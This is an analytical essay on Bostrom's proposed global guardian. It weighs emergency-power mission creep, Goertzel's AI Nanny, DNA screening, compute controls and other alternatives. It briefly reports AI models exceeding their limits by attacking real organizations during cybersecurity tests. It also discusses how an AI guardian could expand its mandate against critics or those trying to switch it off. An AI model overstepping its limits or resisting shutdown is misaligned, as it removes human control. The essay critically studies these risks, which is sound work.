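A guardian that nobody could remove would be less frightening if it could only do one job. Bostrom's argument supports a narrow job, stopping acts that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose, such as releasing a plague. The worry is mission creep, where a power granted for one purpose spreads to others. Nobody has run a global guardian, so the best evidence available is the record of the many governments that have taken special powers to deal with a particular danger.

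### Dictators, exceptions and ratchets

The Roman dictatorship had strict limits. The Senate normally decided that the republic needed a dictator and a consul then named one, so nobody could declare an emergency and put himself in charge of it. The dictator received a specific task, which was often fighting a war but could be holding an election or hammering a ritual nail into a temple wall. He was supposed to resign as soon as he finished, even if his six months weren't up. By tradition, Cincinnatus defeated the Aequi in 458 BC and resigned after about two weeks. Sulla had the much broader task of rewriting the laws.

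The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt doubted that law could limit emergency powers. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens with the claim that the sovereign is whoever "decides on the exception". No law can describe every emergency or everything that might be needed to end it, so somebody has to judge when the normal rules stop applying. Schmitt thought that this person holds the real power, whatever the constitution says. He was a partisan who defended broad presidential powers in the 1920s and joined the Nazi party in 1933. Rome also kept the decision to declare an emergency separate from the emergency powers themselves for about three centuries. But his claim fits a global guardian well. Someone has to decide whether an unfamiliar invention is a black ball, and if only the guardian has the necessary information, nobody else can check its decision.

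Powers can also outlast an emergency without anyone seizing them. The economic historian Robert Higgs described this as a ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). During a crisis, the public wants the government to act, and the government acquires new powers, staff and money. It gives up most of these afterwards but not all, because the new agencies and the people who benefit from them resist, and everyone else has become used to the changes. The top rate of US federal income tax, for example, rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918, then fell only to 25 per cent in 1925. France's state of emergency after the 2015 Paris attacks lasted two years, and before it ended, parliament wrote milder versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law.

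American taxes might have risen without a war, so the ratchet may not explain the whole difference. The theory also depends on crises ending, because governments give powers back only once a crisis is over.

### Emergency rule in Germany and the United States

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president take whatever measures were necessary to restore public order, and suspend seven basic rights. The Reichstag, the elected parliament, could cancel any measure by majority vote. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used the article 136 times, at first mainly against uprisings but later also to manage the economy. From 1930, chancellors without a majority in parliament used it to govern.

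| Year | Laws passed by the Reichstag | Emergency decrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 34 | 44 |
| 1932 | 5 | 66 |

In July 1930 the Reichstag cancelled a budget decree. President Hindenburg dissolved it and issued the decree again. In February 1933, the day after the Reichstag fire, he signed a decree suspending civil liberties that stayed in force until 1945. Article 48 didn't destroy German democracy by itself, since the Depression had left the Reichstag without a workable majority, but by 1933 Germans were used to rule by decree.

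About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater emergency powers. The effect was larger where governments could declare an emergency more easily. Bjørnskov and Voigt hadn't expected this, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. The study doesn't prove that the powers cause deaths, because badly governed countries may be more likely to have such constitutions. But it is evidence against assuming that more emergency power gives people more protection.

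The US Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to control such powers. A president who declares an emergency can use powers in 137 legal provisions, according to Goitein's *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025). Each emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress can end it sooner, as Harvard EELP's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains.

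US presidents renew most national emergencies. Aftergood (2019) reported in *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* that 30 were in effect in February 2019. By late June 2026, Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* listed at least 44 that a president had renewed within the past year. The oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis of November 1979. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency, as Little (2025) notes. In 2024 President Biden renewed the emergency declared after the September 2001 attacks for a reason that could be valid forever, "because the terrorist threat continues" (notice reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*).

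Most of these emergencies authorize sanctions on foreigners, so the total exaggerates how much Americans live under emergency rule. How presidents' use of them has changed is more worrying. Before 2019, the few emergencies that didn't rely on the sanctions law all followed sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. That year, President Trump declared one to build a border wall after Congress refused him the money. Biden later tried to use emergency powers to forgive student debt, but the Supreme Court stopped him. Goitein counts nine more declarations in the first eight months of Trump's second term, almost all to bypass Congress on matters such as energy and tariffs.

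### Surveillance after 2001

Surveillance laws are closer to what a guardian would need. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, whose section 215 allowed the FBI to obtain business records for terrorism investigations. In 2006 the secret court that supervises such surveillance accepted that nearly all Americans' telephone records were "relevant" to these investigations, because a terrorist's contacts might be among them. Most of the public learned of this only when Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, leaked an order from the court in 2013.

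Officials said the NSA's surveillance had helped to stop dozens of plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, examined the classified evidence. It reported in 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the telephone programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. A smaller replacement cost about $100 million and gave the FBI new information only twice before the NSA shut it down in 2019. This is mixed evidence about mission creep, because the power grew enormously through the interpretation of one word, but a leak, an audit and a new law eventually reversed that growth.

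Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has lasted longer, probably because it's more useful. It lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The government says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, according to Michigan Public (2026).

Congress created section 702 in 2008 to deal with terrorism and other foreign threats. Goitein told the Senate in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (2026) that the number of targets rose from 89,138 in 2013 to 291,824 in 2024. It reached 349,823 in 2025, nearly four times the 2013 figure (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). When Congress renewed the law in 2024, it added the international drug trade to the law's purposes and required more kinds of companies to help (JURIST,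 *Controversy and Change*, 2024). Congress also let agencies search the data to vet foreigners who want to visit the United States. Each addition had a respectable reason; opioids, for example, were killing tens of thousands of Americans a year.

The FBI often broke the rules on searching this data for Americans' communications. From 2018 to 2024, the law required a warrant in some criminal investigations, and Goitein says that the FBI never complied. Between 2020 and early 2022, its staff made more than 278,000 improper searches, including for protesters, journalists and political donors, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*. Oversight then seems to have helped, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that the FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. But the FBI failed to track searches made with one of its tools,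 so Goitein warns that nobody knows the true number.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. The House had rejected a temporary extension by 218 votes to 198, largely in protest at Trump's choice of acting intelligence director, AP (2026) reported. Collection continued because existing court orders remain valid until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). When Yahoo refused to cooperate during a similar gap in 2008, the court ordered it to comply, and Congress later strengthened the rule that keeps old orders in force, according to the Brennan Center.

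Shortly before the law expired, two senators urged the administration to prepare an executive order to replace it if necessary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target after March. The expiry date has therefore given Congress bargaining power, but the surveillance will have continued for nine months after the law expired.

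### Powers that governments gave up

Many governments returned the powers they took during the Covid-19 pandemic. Britain's Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers lapsed in March 2022. Denmark passed a sweeping epidemic law in March 2020 that expired after a year, and its replacement gave parliament more control. Congress ended the American Covid emergency in April 2023. But Hungary's government kept emergency powers by declaring a new emergency over the war in Ukraine when its pandemic emergency was about to end in 2022.

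These cases show that a ratchet isn't inevitable. They are less reassuring about a guardian, because lockdowns gave almost everyone a reason to demand an end to the restrictions, and people could follow the number of infections for themselves. Surveillance doesn't noticeably inconvenience most people, and those it harms may never find out. A guardian would probably need some visible restrictions, but much of its power would be similarly hard to notice.

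### Why this mandate would be hard to limit

Bostrom's 99 per cent test applies to the final act, not to all the steps a guardian might take to prevent it. Almost everyone opposes releasing a plague, but many people would defend a student's right to read about viruses or buy laboratory equipment. Suppose ten million people study the relevant biology and 100 of them want to use it for mass murder. A guardian that waits for the last step can concentrate on those 100. If it acts at the first step, by limiting who may study biology, it restricts about 100,000 innocent people for each would-be murderer. Acting early is safer, but it takes the guardian further from what 99 per cent of people have agreed to forbid.

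A fixed list of forbidden acts could cover known pathogens but not inventions that nobody has thought of, which are the main reason for having a general guardian. If legislators instead give the guardian a duty to stop any sufficiently dangerous technology, it has to decide what qualifies.

Experience wouldn't settle whether the guardian was still necessary. Suppose people initially think there is an even chance that the world needs it. If the world does need it, the guardian has a 95 per cent chance of preventing disaster in any decade, and if the world doesn't, no disaster would happen anyway. The chance that the world needs the guardian then falls only from 50 to 49 per cent after a decade without a disaster, and to 37 per cent after a century without one.

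The guardian might also have to keep its evidence secret, since a description of a home-made weapon could teach people to build it. Outsiders would then have to accept its claims of success or rely on auditors who were allowed to see the evidence, as Americans did with the telephone records.

Finally, this emergency might never end. Bostrom writes that if no protective technology is possible and people don't lose the dangerous knowledge, the world becomes "permanently vulnerable". In Higgs's ratchet, powers grow during each crisis and shrink a little afterward, so in a permanent crisis they would only grow.

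### How far Goertzel's list already reaches

Goertzel intends his AI Nanny to be temporary and benevolent, but its goals leave a lot of room for its mandate to expand. That mandate would include preventing "technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals". Those goals range from helping to abolish disease to handing over the world within 200 years.

A rival AI would clearly fall under this mandate, even if it was harmless to people. So would strong encryption, if it hid things from the Nanny's surveillance. A research group that believed the Nanny had gone wrong and was working on a way to switch it off would be developing the kind of technology the Nanny has to prevent. Critics who only argued against the Nanny would be safe if "technology" were read narrowly, but Bostrom's definition includes ideologies and ways of organizing people, so an opposition movement could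 count too.

The mandate also conflicts with the time limit. The AI meant to replace the Nanny would be more intelligent than the Nanny, and so would be the greatest threat to its control. The Nanny would have to distinguish its proper successor from a dangerous rival. When critics asked how it would spot a technology smarter than itself, Goertzel compared it to a friendly, intelligent person supervising the creative projects of "a room full of chimps". Such supervision may be effective prevention, but the people under it would have no say in which projects continue.

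The Nanny's inhibition against doing what a strong majority would oppose might not protect its critics, because a majority may be willing to see an unpopular minority silenced. The Nanny itself would also predict what the majority would oppose, and Goertzel doesn't say which goal takes priority when two conflict.

### Which remedies could bind a guardian?

Rome separated the people who declared an emergency from the person who acted on it, which is a good starting point. An international assembly could decide which technologies to ban, and the guardian could enforce only those bans. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that easily declared emergencies are associated with worse results, which gives this some support. The separation would work less well if the assembly depended on the guardian for information. Members who hear only one account of a danger will usually approve the response, so the assembly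 would need its own scientists.

Sunset clauses make the holder of a power ask for it again. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) argues that the expiry of section 702 gave Congress an opportunity for active oversight. But the law that let Hitler's government legislate without parliament also had a four-year limit. When it was due to expire in 1937, the Reichstag contained only Nazis and their guests, and they renewed it.

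The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman designed a stronger version in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The executive could act alone for a week or two after a terrorist attack. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two months. The next extension would need 60 per cent, the one after 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent, so continuing the emergency would soon require opposition votes.

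American law does nearly the opposite. In 2019 Congress voted to end the border wall emergency, and Trump vetoed the resolution. The House voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, short of the necessary two-thirds, so the emergency continued with the support of only 42 per cent of those voting, whereas Ackerman's rule would have ended it.

Ackerman's rule suits temporary emergencies. Under it, slightly more than a fifth of the legislators could switch off the defence against a home-made weapon, even if that weapon really could destroy civilization. Applying the rule to each new power would make more sense. The guardian could keep its authority over engineered plagues, for example, while a ban on some other technology would lapse unless growing majorities renewed it. That would slow mission creep without repeatedly putting the whole system at risk.

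Outside auditors also need protection from the people they audit. The oversight board that found the telephone programme ineffective lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump dismissed its three Democratic members. Auditors of an AI guardian would also have difficulty understanding a system more intelligent than they are.

Fixing the guardian's goals in software would stop anyone from openly adding drug enforcement to its duties, but the existing goals could still come to cover more and more. The telephone programme grew because officials and judges read "relevant" very broadly, and an AI could read "dangerous technology" just as broadly without any change to its code. Fixed goals would also prevent people from narrowing the mandate if they later found it too broad.

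All these remedies specify when the guardian must stop, but like the Roman dictators' time limit, they work only if somebody else has the power to enforce them. The guardian's makers could try to build obedience to votes and auditors into its goals, but they would then be relying on its alignment, which is what the votes and auditors were meant to check. Alternatively, they could keep it dependent on others, for example by letting them control its electricity and spare parts. That could work against an AI that only monitors and advises, but it would be much harder with one capable of disarming a great power.

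### Would an AI without ambition avoid the problem?

Some mission creep comes from human motives that an AI might not have. Officials want larger budgets and more interesting careers, and politicians want to spy on their opponents. An AI could also follow procedures better than people do. A database that refused to run a search without a warrant would have prevented the FBI from ignoring the warrant rule for six years, and one that logged every search would have let the auditors count them.

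A mandate can also expand without anyone's ambition. Officials err on the side of surveillance because the public will blame them for an attack they missed but may never hear about an innocent person they watched. An AI's makers would probably build in the same bias, since a missed attack could kill over a billion people.

The bias could become extreme. Suppose one person in a million would attack if they could, each has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding, and one success would kill 1.23 billion people. Locking up people at random would then save, on average, about one life for every 81 prisoners. An AI that only minimized expected deaths might favor this policy. Its makers could forbid it to imprison people without evidence, but they would have to think of every such rule in advance, or give it a sense of proportion that nobody yet knows how to specify.

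The AI models that attacked real organizations during cybersecurity tests also exceeded their limits without ambition, while trying to complete the tasks people had given them.

People would also ask the guardian to do more. Congress, not the FBI, added drug trafficking to section 702, when voters wanted something done about opioids. Once a guardian could find a hidden laboratory anywhere in the world, the parents of people who had died from fentanyl would ask why it ignored the laboratories that made the drug. Governments would find it hard to defend a mandate that kept the guardian from preventing such deaths.

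## Can the danger be contained without a single guardian?

A guardian whose mandate would be so hard to limit is worth considering only if less drastic measures would fail. Premise 3 of the argument is that only very reliable policing and strong global governance give general protection against dangerous inventions. But governments have already started on several less drastic measures, which together might also give that protection.

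### Getting the defence before the weapon

One option is Bostrom's own policy of differential technological development, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, Bostrom argues, the order still matters, because a defence that arrives before the threat leaves no period of vulnerability. He would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, since slightly cheaper nuclear power could hardly make up for making nuclear bombs easier to build. He would encourage better ways to detect outbreaks and secret weapons programmes.

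Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls a cheap and simple way of causing a catastrophe a "recipe for ruin". Good defences can make some of these recipes harmless, but he thinks others may be "dominant", meaning extremely difficult to defend against no matter what else people have invented. His extreme example is an easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. The only protection would be for every country to suppress the science that leads to it.

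Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned differential development into a broader programme in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive or decentralized and "acc" for acceleration. It covers physical infrastructure, disease, computer security and misinformation. Many of the defences it promotes work without anyone deciding who is dangerous. For example, an air filter removes a virus whether it was released deliberately or spread naturally.

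Markets supply some defences well and others badly. Airlines pay for safety because passengers avoid airlines that crash. But suppose cleaner air in an office costs $100 per worker, saves the employer $60 in sick leave, and saves the workers' families and other contacts $90. The employer won't buy it, although the total benefit is $150. Protection against a rare catastrophe is even harder to sell, because most of the people it would save are not customers. AI companies' incentives have a similar gap. Customers will pay for a system that does what they ask, but they have less reason to pay for safeguards against misuse by a group like Aum Shinrikyo.

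Governments can fill such gaps with money. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to buy pneumonia vaccines for poor countries, which gave companies a reason to supply them. A few willing donors did this without a world authority.

It isn't always clear which technologies are defensive. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Nielsen quotes, wrote in 1955 that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". AI that helps engineers find and fix software flaws also helps attackers find them. A technology that protects people against one type of vulnerability can also create another. A missile shield protects cities, but it could make a first strike more tempting because its owner would have less to fear from retaliation.

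### Making attacks survivable

Resilience means limiting the damage after prevention has failed. It is most promising against disease, because an epidemic shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would normally infect three, two measures that each halve transmission are enough, since 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Both measures can be far less reliable than a police force that can miss only one attacker in 820,000. If each infected person would normally infect about 15 others, as with measles, the same two measures would reduce that only to 3.75, and the epidemic would keep growing.

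Cleaning indoor air is a cheap way to start. Dal Porto and colleagues (2022) tested a home-made cleaner built from a fan and five filters for around $100. It cleaned at least 1,000 cubic metres of air an hour. In a classroom of 200 cubic metres, that is equivalent to replacing all the air five times an hour, the minimum that US health officials advise. Ultraviolet lamps can be much more effective. Eadie and colleagues (2022) removed 98 per cent of the airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber, using lamps with a wavelength that appears to be safe for people in the room.

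Results in occupied buildings have been less impressive. In schools near Philadelphia in 1941, about 13 per cent of susceptible children caught measles where ultraviolet lamps were installed, compared with 54 per cent elsewhere. Later school trials found less benefit, perhaps because the children also met on buses and at home. In a randomized trial in Australian aged-care homes, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025, respiratory infections were about 9 per cent lower with the lamps, a difference chance could easily explain. Clean air probably has to cover most of the places where people meet before it can stop an epidemic.

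Early detection gives the other defences time to work. If infections double every three days, raising the alarm two weeks earlier means that about one twenty-fifth as many people are infected at that point. In 2022 British officials found poliovirus in London's sewage and offered a vaccine to all children aged one to nine in the city, and nobody there was paralysed. But they were looking for a known virus, and to notice an engineered one, laboratories would have to sequence everything in the sewage and recognize what was new. The US system is "structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026).

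The most important defence depends on how the disease spreads. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023), by Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, distinguishes "stealth" pandemics, which infect a large part of the population before people fall ill, from "wildfire" pandemics, which spread too fast for vaccines to arrive in time. Sewage monitoring is most useful against stealth pandemics, while the priority in a wildfire pandemic is protective equipment for the workers who maintain food, water and electricity supplies.

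A reusable respirator costs roughly $30, so one for every person on Earth would cost about $250 billion. At the price Bostrom imagines, his High-tech Panopticon would cost $1.15 trillion every year. Governments would also have to store the respirators, replace the filters and persuade people to wear them. And respirators wouldn't protect crops or wildlife from an organism such as mirror bacteria.

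*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of preparation as a deterrent as well as a protection. It might deter even some members of the apocalyptic residual, who don't fear punishment but may not want to spend years on an attack that is likely to fail.

Computer systems can also become much harder to attack. In a project run by the US military research agency DARPA, engineers rebuilt an unmanned helicopter's software and proved mathematically that key parts behaved as specified. Professional hackers who started with access to one part of the system couldn't take over the rest. Getting everyone to use secure software is harder than building it. Microsoft released a fix two months before the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which still disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts.

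These measures mainly address Type-1 vulnerabilities, and they work far better against germs and computer viruses than against explosives. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass and a battery, clean air and secure software wouldn't protect cities.

### Checking orders for DNA

Another approach is to monitor one step that an attacker has to take. People who want to build a virus from its genetic sequence need physical DNA, and laboratories usually order it from specialist companies. Companies that screen their orders compare each one with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This is also surveillance, but it affects only people who buy DNA.

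On 5 November 2026 the White House issued rules that take full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA, and report suspicious ones. New machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorized. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

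The rules don't cover privately funded buyers, who do an estimated quarter of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole market, and major American suppliers support such a law. Scientists and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in a June letter, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Two other gaps are that older DNA-printing machines remain in use and that people can alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch, according to the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report on the policy.

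Screening has performed badly so far. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. It also describes a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to a fictitious organization that had no laboratory. The 36 included 12 of the 13 members of the industry's screening consortium.

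In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to be screening by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80 per cent screen, 90 per cent of those catch a dangerous order, and the buyer can't tell which suppliers are careless. The first order has a 28 per cent chance of getting through. A buyer who can try ten suppliers without consequences has a 96 per cent chance of success, but the chance stays at 28 per cent if the first refusal leads to an arrest. So reporting suspicious orders to the police matters as much as refusing them.

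The buyer could still order from a country without such rules. The European Union is considering fines of up to 5 per cent of a supplier's worldwide revenue, and Britain has only voluntary guidance. China and India have no national policy, although large Chinese suppliers have joined the industry consortium. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) argue in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies would have to follow American rules to sell to American customers, so a US law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. That would be a large gain and would not need a treaty, but a determined attacker would look for a supplier in the other half. Covering all orders would require every government to cooperate, or a few large markets to refuse to trade with countries that didn't.

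### Counting the chips

Advanced AI also has a bottleneck, because developers train the largest models on huge numbers of specialized chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that these chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because governments can find large data centres, count the chips and stop someone from buying more. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips.

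Some laws already single out AI models by the computing power used to train them. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California requires large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Neither law limits how much computing power anyone may use.

A fixed threshold weakens as algorithms improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 5.5 × 10²³ in five years, less than a hundredth as many. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would have to watch more and more people. Running a finished model also takes much less computing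 power than training it, so these controls do little once someone has published or stolen a dangerous one.

This is a way to gain time against two dangers: a race between states to build powerful AI and the help such AI might give to individual attackers. It does nothing about dangerous inventions that don't depend on AI.

### One institution or several?

Even if the world needs several measures, a single organization could run them. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of trade and environmental agreements to consider whether one should do so for AI. They use "centralization" to mean putting an issue under one umbrella body, which would have much less power than a guardian.

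One argument for centralization is that separate bodies can make contradictory rules. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. No environmental body had the authority to resolve the conflict, and governments didn't agree to phase down the replacements until 2016. A central body also saves money, especially for poor countries and campaign groups that can't afford to send people to dozens of meetings. It can also influence states and other institutions. The World Trade Organization is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules.

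But large agreements take a long time to negotiate. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26 per cent. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. A central body must also choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left. Once a single institution is established, lobbyists can concentrate on it, and it may not adapt when technology changes.

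When there are several institutions, governments and campaigners can look for a more favourable one, which can help or hurt. Campaigners against landmines left a slow UN process and won a separate treaty banning the weapons, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Powerful states can also move an issue to a body that suits them, or to one with no power.

Cihon and colleagues note that a decentralized system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. This is reassuring only if the parts can do each other's work. Suppose five institutions each have an independent 10 per cent chance of failing. If any one of them can protect the world alone, the chance of disaster is one in 100,000. If each guards against a different danger, the chance that at least one danger goes unguarded is 41 per cent. Separate agencies for pathogens, AI and nuclear weapons would be closer to the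 second case, so they would need overlapping duties.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that the details of an institution matter more than whether it is centralised, and that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". That warning applies more strongly to a guardian, because it could stop its members from leaving or setting up a rival.

### Treaties, sabotage and a switch

Some proposals that avoid a world government still involve a lot of global power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, published a draft treaty in November 2025 to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, well below what leading models already used. Anyone who owned more than 16 of 2025's top-end chips would have to keep them in monitored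 facilities. Sixteen such chips running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed would take about five years to reach the training limit.

The treaty would also ban research that makes superintelligence easier to build or the rules harder to verify. Inspectors can count chips, but to enforce this ban they would need to know what researchers were working on. MIRI's paper acknowledges that better algorithms could weaken the agreement and that governments don't yet have the political will for it. The treaty wouldn't create a world state, but it would require worldwide inspection and some way to stop countries that refused to join. If one of those countries had nuclear weapons, the coalition might have to choose between tolerating its AI project and risking a war.

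In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose relying on the rivalry between states instead. They think a state trying to dominate the world with AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and argue that the great powers are already in this situation. They also want governments to track AI chips much as they track the material for nuclear bombs, to keep powerful AI away from terrorists.

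The threat of sabotage could deter states from the dangerous attempt to install a guardian by force, without any need for a central authority. But each state would have to judge from outside whether a rival's project had gone too far. That would be harder than recognising a missile strike, because an AI breakthrough might look like ordinary work in a data centre. A state that reacted too early might start a war, but if it waited too long, its rival's AI might already be able to defend itself.

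Buterin favors decentralization, but he has also considered a global switch. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggests that if milder rules aren't enough, governments could prepare to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would work only if they received new digital signatures every week from three international bodies. The same signatures would activate every chip, so the bodies couldn't switch off one country or company alone. This helps guard against abuse, because anyone who misused the switch would lose computing power too, but it also makes the switch too blunt for everyday policing.

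| Measure | Main vulnerabilities it addresses | What it centralizes |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive technology and resilience | Type-1, especially disease and hacking | Little beyond public spending |
| DNA screening | Type-1, in biology | Lists of dangerous sequences and reports of suspicious orders |
| MIRI's treaty | AI races between states, misuse and accidents | Worldwide control of advanced AI chips and research |
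| Threats of sabotage | AI races between states (Type-2a) | Nothing, but great powers can veto each other's projects |
| Buterin's switch | Sudden dangers from AI | One power, to pause nearly all large-scale AI |

### How much more would a guardian cover?

Bostrom argues against stopping at partial measures because their protection "covers only special subsets of scenarios, and might be temporary". The evidence supports both points. DNA screening does not protect against a bomb, and better DNA printers or algorithms could eventually defeat today's controls.

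But a guardian's protection would be partial too. Bostrom says only that intense policing and effective global governance would together stabilize "most vulnerabilities". They would do little about Type-0 accidents, and they could fail against a weapon so quick to make that the police arrived too late. The protection might also be temporary, since people could learn to evade the guardian's surveillance or bring it down.

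The guardian should therefore get credit only for preventing disasters that the other measures would not. In the earlier example, a working guardian cuts the risk of devastation this century from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. If the partial measures would halve the risk anyway, the guardian's advantage is 8 percentage points, not 18. Nobody knows the real figures, but every improvement in the partial measures makes the guardian's advantage smaller.

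A defender of the guardian can answer that those 8 points might include the worst cases, in which one person can kill billions and no physical defence works. If such a weapon is possible, protection against everything else won't be enough. Temporary measures could still be very valuable if they delay the weapon until people have found a defence or learned how to build surveillance that is harder to abuse.

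## How should catastrophe be weighed against a bad guardian?

A guardian might prevent disasters that nothing else could and still do more harm than good. Premise 6 of the argument denies this, and a simple model with four quantities can test it:

- V is the chance of civilizational devastation without a guardian.
- r is the share of that chance a guardian would remove.
- G is the chance that the guardian turns out lastingly bad.
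- L is how bad that would be relative to devastation.

Before its everyday costs, a guardian is worth having only if

rV > GL.

Suppose the chance of devastation over the next century is 20 per cent without a guardian, and a guardian would remove 80 per cent of that risk. Suppose also that the guardian has a 10 per cent chance of turning out bad, and that a bad guardian is exactly as bad as devastation. The guardian then removes 16 percentage points of risk and adds 10. If vaccines, DNA screening and other measures first cut the chance of devastation to 8 per cent, the guardian removes only 6.4 points and still adds 10. With the other assumptions held fixed, the guardian adds more risk than it removes when the chance of devastation falls below 12.5 per cent. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

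For Bostrom, the strength of the reason for a guardian, rV, is roughly proportional to the danger, V. But even a modest fall in V can reverse the decision about whether to have one.

G should count only the risk that the guardian adds. A lasting tyranny could also arise without one, though estimates of that chance, such as Caplan's, are guesswork. If the chance is 4 per cent anyway, a guardian with a 10 per cent chance of turning bad adds only 6 percentage points. But a corrupt guardian might also stop preventing catastrophes entirely, which would reduce the benefit from 16 points to 14.4, because the chance of getting the protection would be only 90 per cent.

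The everyday harms of monitoring could matter more than either correction. They can be compared with a disaster by counting years of good life lost. If a disaster kills 15 per cent of humanity and each victim loses 40 years, the loss averages 6 years per person. If constant monitoring makes everyone's life 1 per cent worse for a century, the loss is 1 year per person. That is a sixth of the loss from the disaster, so it is as bad as adding about 17 percentage points to the risk of one, far more than the guardian's advantage of 6 points. The advantage disappears once monitoring makes life 0.36 per cent worse. This count understates the disaster because it leaves out the survivors' grief and poverty, but even doubling the loss from the disaster would raise the limit only to 0.72 per cent.

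Bostrom himself suggests that people who think everything they do is on the record may become "more guarded and blandly conventional". He also lists everyday benefits. Surveillance could nearly eliminate many crimes, and global governance could prevent smaller wars and reduce military spending. If he is right about these benefits, the guardian might do more good than harm even in a world with no black balls. Nobody knows whether these effects would be good or bad overall, but they would begin at once and reach everyone, while the catastrophe might never happen.

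### How bad would a bad guardian be?

The same method gives a rough value for L. If a tyranny made everyone's life 20 per cent worse for 30 years, the loss would be 6 years per person, the same as in the disaster, so L would be 1. If it lasted a thousand years and the population stayed the same size, the loss would be 200 years per person, and L would be about 33. The guardian in the example would then be worth having only if G was below about 0.5 per cent.

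L is so large in the second case because people recover from most disasters. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and the population regained its old size within about two hundred years.

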